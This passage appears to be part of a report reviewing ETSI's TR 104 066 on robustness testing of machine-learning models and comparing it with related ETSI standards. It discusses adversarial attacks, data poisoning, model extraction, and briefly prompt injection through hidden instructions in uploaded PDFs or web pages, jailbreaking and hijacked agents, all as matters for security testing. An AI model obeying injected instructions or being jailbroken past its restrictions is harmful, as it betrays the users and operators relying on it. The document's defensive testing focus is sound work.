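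For example, a model might round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. Its output would stay flat almost everywhere and jump at the rounding points. Nearly every sampled slope would be zero, so the model could score as highly robust even if one jump could change its answer. A tester can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes, but has to know that the problem exists. CLEVER can also be slow. Dong and colleagues needed 12 hours on a graphics processor to calculate it for one network, and they used only 50 images for networks of that family.

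A successful attack shows that the model is not robust to alterations of that size. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because a stronger attack may still succeed, as happened with defensive distillation. Only an exact check, or a proven lower limit on the size of harmful alterations, can guarantee that none exist within a given size.

Exact checks soon require a lot of computation as networks grow. Each ReLU can be in one of two states, so going through every combination for just 30 neurons would mean checking more than a billion. Practical methods rule out many combinations at once, but in 2019 Dong and colleagues wrote that these methods still did not scale to the leading networks of the time. ETSI warns that checking global robustness can be infeasible for large networks.

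Global robustness extends the requirement to all inputs. ETSI describes it as every classification staying the same under small alterations, which is normally impossible for an image classifier. The classification has to change somewhere between a picture of a stop sign and one of a speed-limit sign, so a small alteration can always change the result for pictures next to that point. ETSI's formula is more realistic because it limits only how much the output scores may change.

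### What the tester has to decide

Robustness is a property of the model and does not measure how much testing has been done. The Lipschitz constant, for example, depends on the weights, so running more tests does not change it. A robustness target therefore works as a stop criterion only if the developer retrains the model between rounds of testing. Without retraining, the model either meets the target before the first test or never meets it.

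ETSI sets no numerical target for any of its measures. A tester who uses coverage has to choose the activation threshold or the number of sections, and this choice can largely determine the result. A requirement of "90 per cent neuron coverage" is therefore incomplete unless it states the threshold. Ren and colleagues found that the same texts gave Llama-2 a neuron coverage of 97 per cent at a threshold of 0.25 and 37 per cent at 0.75.

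For robustness, the tester needs to choose a norm, the largest alteration the model should withstand, the inputs to check, and the share of them that must pass. The tester also needs to say whether the evidence will come from attacks, an estimate such as CLEVER, or a proof. For the traffic-sign model, a complete target might be that at least 99 per cent of stop-sign photographs keep their label when no pixel changes by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255, with a proof for each photograph in the sample.

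Sample size matters too. If the tester picks 300 photographs at random and all of them pass, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar photographs would fail. That may be enough when the only threat is accidental noise, but not when an attacker is looking for the photographs that fail.

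## Who uses the report and how it compares with other AI testing standards

Two later ETSI documents refer readers to TR 104 066, but it is hard to find evidence that anyone outside ETSI uses it to test models. A developer who has to show that an AI system has had enough security testing will also need other documents. The most important is a European Standard from December 2025, which requires testing but doesn't specify how much.

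### Documents that cite the report

Some documents only list the report. KIOS's *Certification and Evaluation* includes TR 104 066 in a table of standards for GuardAI, a research project, and *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) lists it among the committee's publications. Neither shows that anyone has applied the report's methods.

ETSI's *AI Testing; Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (TR 103 910, 2025) makes the fullest use of TR 104 066. This 90-page report by the testing committee TC MTS takes its definition of an adversarial example from TR 104 066 and refers readers to it for a fuller overview of attacks. It also recommends TR 104 066 as one of two good summaries of coverage criteria, but in the next sentence it cites the finding by Dong and colleagues that coverage has little to do with robustness.

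This is not an independent endorsement, because TC SAI had planned to finish TR 104 066 with TC MTS, and the draft's rapporteur came from Fraunhofer FOKUS, which chairs the TC MTS working group on AI.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered TR 104 128, cites TR 104 066 four times under its principle on testing. Each citation gives only the title, which doesn't help a developer choose a technique. Three of the citations follow advice that includes testing with adversarial inputs, so they are relevant. The fourth follows advice on checking whether a model's outputs reveal its inner workings or training data, and TR 104 066 has no test for either.

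TC SAI, which also wrote TR 104 066, based this guide on one that the UK government had commissioned. The UK version, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, begins with a list of references that includes three other ETSI documents but not TR 104 066, so the committee may have added its own report when it adapted the guide.

Companies often keep security test results confidential, and a tester can take the fast gradient sign method from the original paper without mentioning ETSI. The lack of public case studies therefore doesn't mean that testers have rejected TR 104 066. A standards catalogue lists the July 2024 edition as current, which suggests that ETSI has not revised the report.

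### Four ETSI documents compared

In a March 2023 inventory for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues concluded that existing standards did not fully cover the special features of machine learning, particularly in metrics and testing procedures. ETSI has since published all four documents in the table below, including *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025).

| Document | What it covers | Status | Threats other than altered inputs | When testing is sufficient |
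|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 104 066 | The trained model | Information only | No tests | When the model or tests reach a target set by the tester |
| TR 103 910 | Data, model and surrounding system, from planning to operation | Information only | Poisoning, backdoors, reverse engineering | When the tests meet exit criteria agreed during planning |
| EN 304 223 | AI systems and the organisations that build or run them | Voluntary standard with requirements | Poisoning, reverse engineering, leakage of training data | Not stated |
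| TR 104 128 | Ways to meet the requirements of EN 304 223 | Information only | Poisoning, model extraction, leakage of training data, prompt injection | Not stated, but tests should address the threats identified for the system |

### Testing the system around the model

TR 103 910 covers several topics missing from TR 104 066. These include the software that prepares a model's inputs and interprets its outputs, and the integration tests that TR 104 066 excludes. For a traffic-sign model, this means testing the camera, the image processing and the controller together with the model. TR 103 910 also recommends testing the training data and monitoring the system in use, because its inputs may gradually change.

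The report describes eleven test methods, while TR 104 066 describes three general methods and adversarial attacks. One of the additions is combinatorial testing, which systematically covers combinations of conditions. For example, if photographs of signs vary by distance (four levels), weather (three) and lighting (three), there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, but 12 tests can cover every pair of conditions, such as fog and darkness. Testing only pairs saves work but can miss a fault that appears only when a sign is distant, in fog and in the dark.

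ETSI warns that the share of failed combinations is not a good measure of quality, because some combinations are much more common than others. If the model failed in 2 of the 36 combinations, the raw failure rate would be about 5.6 per cent. If those two made up only 0.5 per cent of driving, the failure rate on the road would be closer to 0.5 per cent. Weighting by frequency makes sense for accidental errors but not for security, since an attacker can wait for rare conditions such as a foggy night.

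Some of the advice is unsound. TC MTS gives an example of metamorphic testing in which flipping a picture of a handwritten digit should not change the model's answer. That is true for 0 and 8, but a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2, so the test could fail a model that works correctly.

TC MTS also writes that it is "still unclear" how to show that testing of a machine-learning system is complete, especially for deep neural networks. It notes that Dong and colleagues did not study some of the more complex coverage criteria, including those that divide up the possible inputs instead of counting neurons. The 36 combinations above are a simple example of such a division. They let a tester see what is missing, such as photographs taken in fog, whereas an inactive neuron rarely has such a clear meaning.

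### A requirement to test, but no minimum

EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code from the UK government. ETSI published a version of it as a Technical Specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December that year. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Endorsement doesn't make the standard compulsory, but a customer can require it in a contract.

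The ninth of the standard's 13 principles, "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation", has two mandatory provisions, marked by the word "shall". Developers must ensure that everything they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process", and operators must test a system before deploying it, with the developers' support. The standard only recommends using independent testers and sharing the results with operators.

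ETSI does not define "appropriate" or specify any technique, number of tests or pass mark. A developer who tried the fast gradient sign method on ten photographs could claim to have tested the model as part of a security assessment. Another provision requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which would make that claim hard to defend, but it doesn't state how strong an attack a system must withstand. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on checking whether a system meets the standard.

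EN 304 223 doesn't cite TR 104 066 anywhere in its list of 25 references, seven of which are for testing. A developer starting from the standard would have to find it in the reference lists of the guide, TR 104 128. The seven testing references do include the AI Exchange from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security. The AI Exchange covers data poisoning and model theft, and has a chapter on security testing that includes open-source tools.

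The standard does more than TR 104 066 to address models that change. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. They also have to repeat their checks on data when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. But it isn't clear when an update counts as major. A spam filter that retrains itself every night might change a great deal over a year without any single update being large enough to require a new security test.

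TS 104 008, a specification from TC MTS, may suit such systems better. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS, it replaces one-off audits with automated checks and continuous collection of evidence while a system is in use.

### Poisoning, extraction, prompt injection and agents

EN 304 223 deals with poisoning mainly through record-keeping. ETSI acknowledges that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Developers who use public data therefore have to document where it came from, and should record at least the source and the date they obtained it. These records help only if someone notices the tampering. For example, if a website reports that someone tampered with its pictures between 3 and 10 March, a developer can check whether the training set includes any it obtained that week.

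The same standard recommends checking that users can't reverse engineer a model or its training data from its outputs. In an example from TR 104 128, the developer of a model that detects fraudulent payments could replace exact fraud scores with broad risk levels, so that each answer reveals less. This makes attacks that depend on small changes in the score harder, but it does not stop the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final answer. A tester who relied on score-based attacks could therefore conclude that the model had become more robust when only its outputs had changed.

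TR 104 128, the guide to EN 304 223, is more specific about prompt injection than the standard itself. EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction, but none of its provisions is specifically about it. The closest recommends checking that outputs don't give operators or users unintended influence over the system, but an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may be neither an operator nor a user. TR 104 128 advises the developer of a chatbot to test for instructions hidden in uploaded PDF files. It also recommends testing language models for jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and for the disclosure of memorised training data.

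AI agents, which can take actions in other software, get less attention. Sotiropoulos lists "excessive agency", a system's ability to act beyond its intended scope, as a threat. EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. This requirement limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it isn't a test of whether an attacker can hijack the agent.

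### Why the report can't show compliance with the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The threats it lists include poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Of these threats, TR 104 066 provides tests only for adversarial examples.

The Act gives developers a simpler way to show compliance: if a system meets a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European Standard written at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. TR 104 066 cannot give this presumption because a Technical Report is not a European Standard.

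A developer can use test results obtained with TR 104 066 or EN 304 223 as evidence, but has to convince the authorities that the evidence is adequate. This applies even though EN 304 223 is a European Standard, because the Commission addressed its May 2023 request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC rather than ETSI. Estonia's catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists "None" under "Directives or regulations".

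TC MTS is now working on test methods, auditing procedures and documentation schemes for the AI Act, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS. The three documents the institute highlights from the committee's work so far are reports and specifications, so they don't give a presumption of conformity either.

### What a developer would take from each document

Suppose a company supplies a traffic-sign classifier to a carmaker under a contract that requires both to follow EN 304 223. The supplier is the developer and the carmaker is the operator, so each has its own duty to test. The standard also requires the supplier to analyse the threats to the model, and the supplier decides that the most serious are altered signs and poisoned training images.

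TR 104 128 advises basing the tests on that analysis, but none of its four example systems is an image classifier. The closest is the fraud detector, for which ETSI recommends adversarial examples and suggests the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The supplier can then use TR 104 066 to choose the attacks. Because the supplier has full access to the model, it might start with the fast gradient sign method and then try the slower Carlini/Wagner attack.

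The supplier also has to decide how many photographs to test. As in the earlier example, if 300 random photographs produce no failures, the supplier can be 95 per cent confident that the overall failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But if the supplier spreads the 300 evenly over the 36 combinations of distance, weather and lighting, each combination gets only about eight. Even if all eight pass, the failure rate for that combination could be as high as about 31 per cent, at the same confidence level. To show that the rate is below about 1 per cent in every combination, the supplier would need about 300 photographs for each, or 10,800 in total.

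The appropriate figure depends on whether the attacker can choose the conditions. If not, the smaller sample may be enough. If someone could put a sticker on a sign and wait for fog, the supplier needs evidence for each combination. None of the four documents specifies which figure the supplier should use.

The supplier would need the record-keeping in EN 304 223 and the data reviews in TR 103 910 to deal with poisoned pictures. A small random review may not be enough. If an attacker had mislabelled 50 of 100,000 training pictures, a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would have only about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one. It would be a better use of time to check the whole set automatically, for example for pictures that look like stop signs but have another label.

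The carmaker then has to test the classifier in the car, and TR 103 910 is the most useful document for this. If the supplier shares its results, as the standard recommends, the carmaker can start with the alterations that came closest to succeeding.
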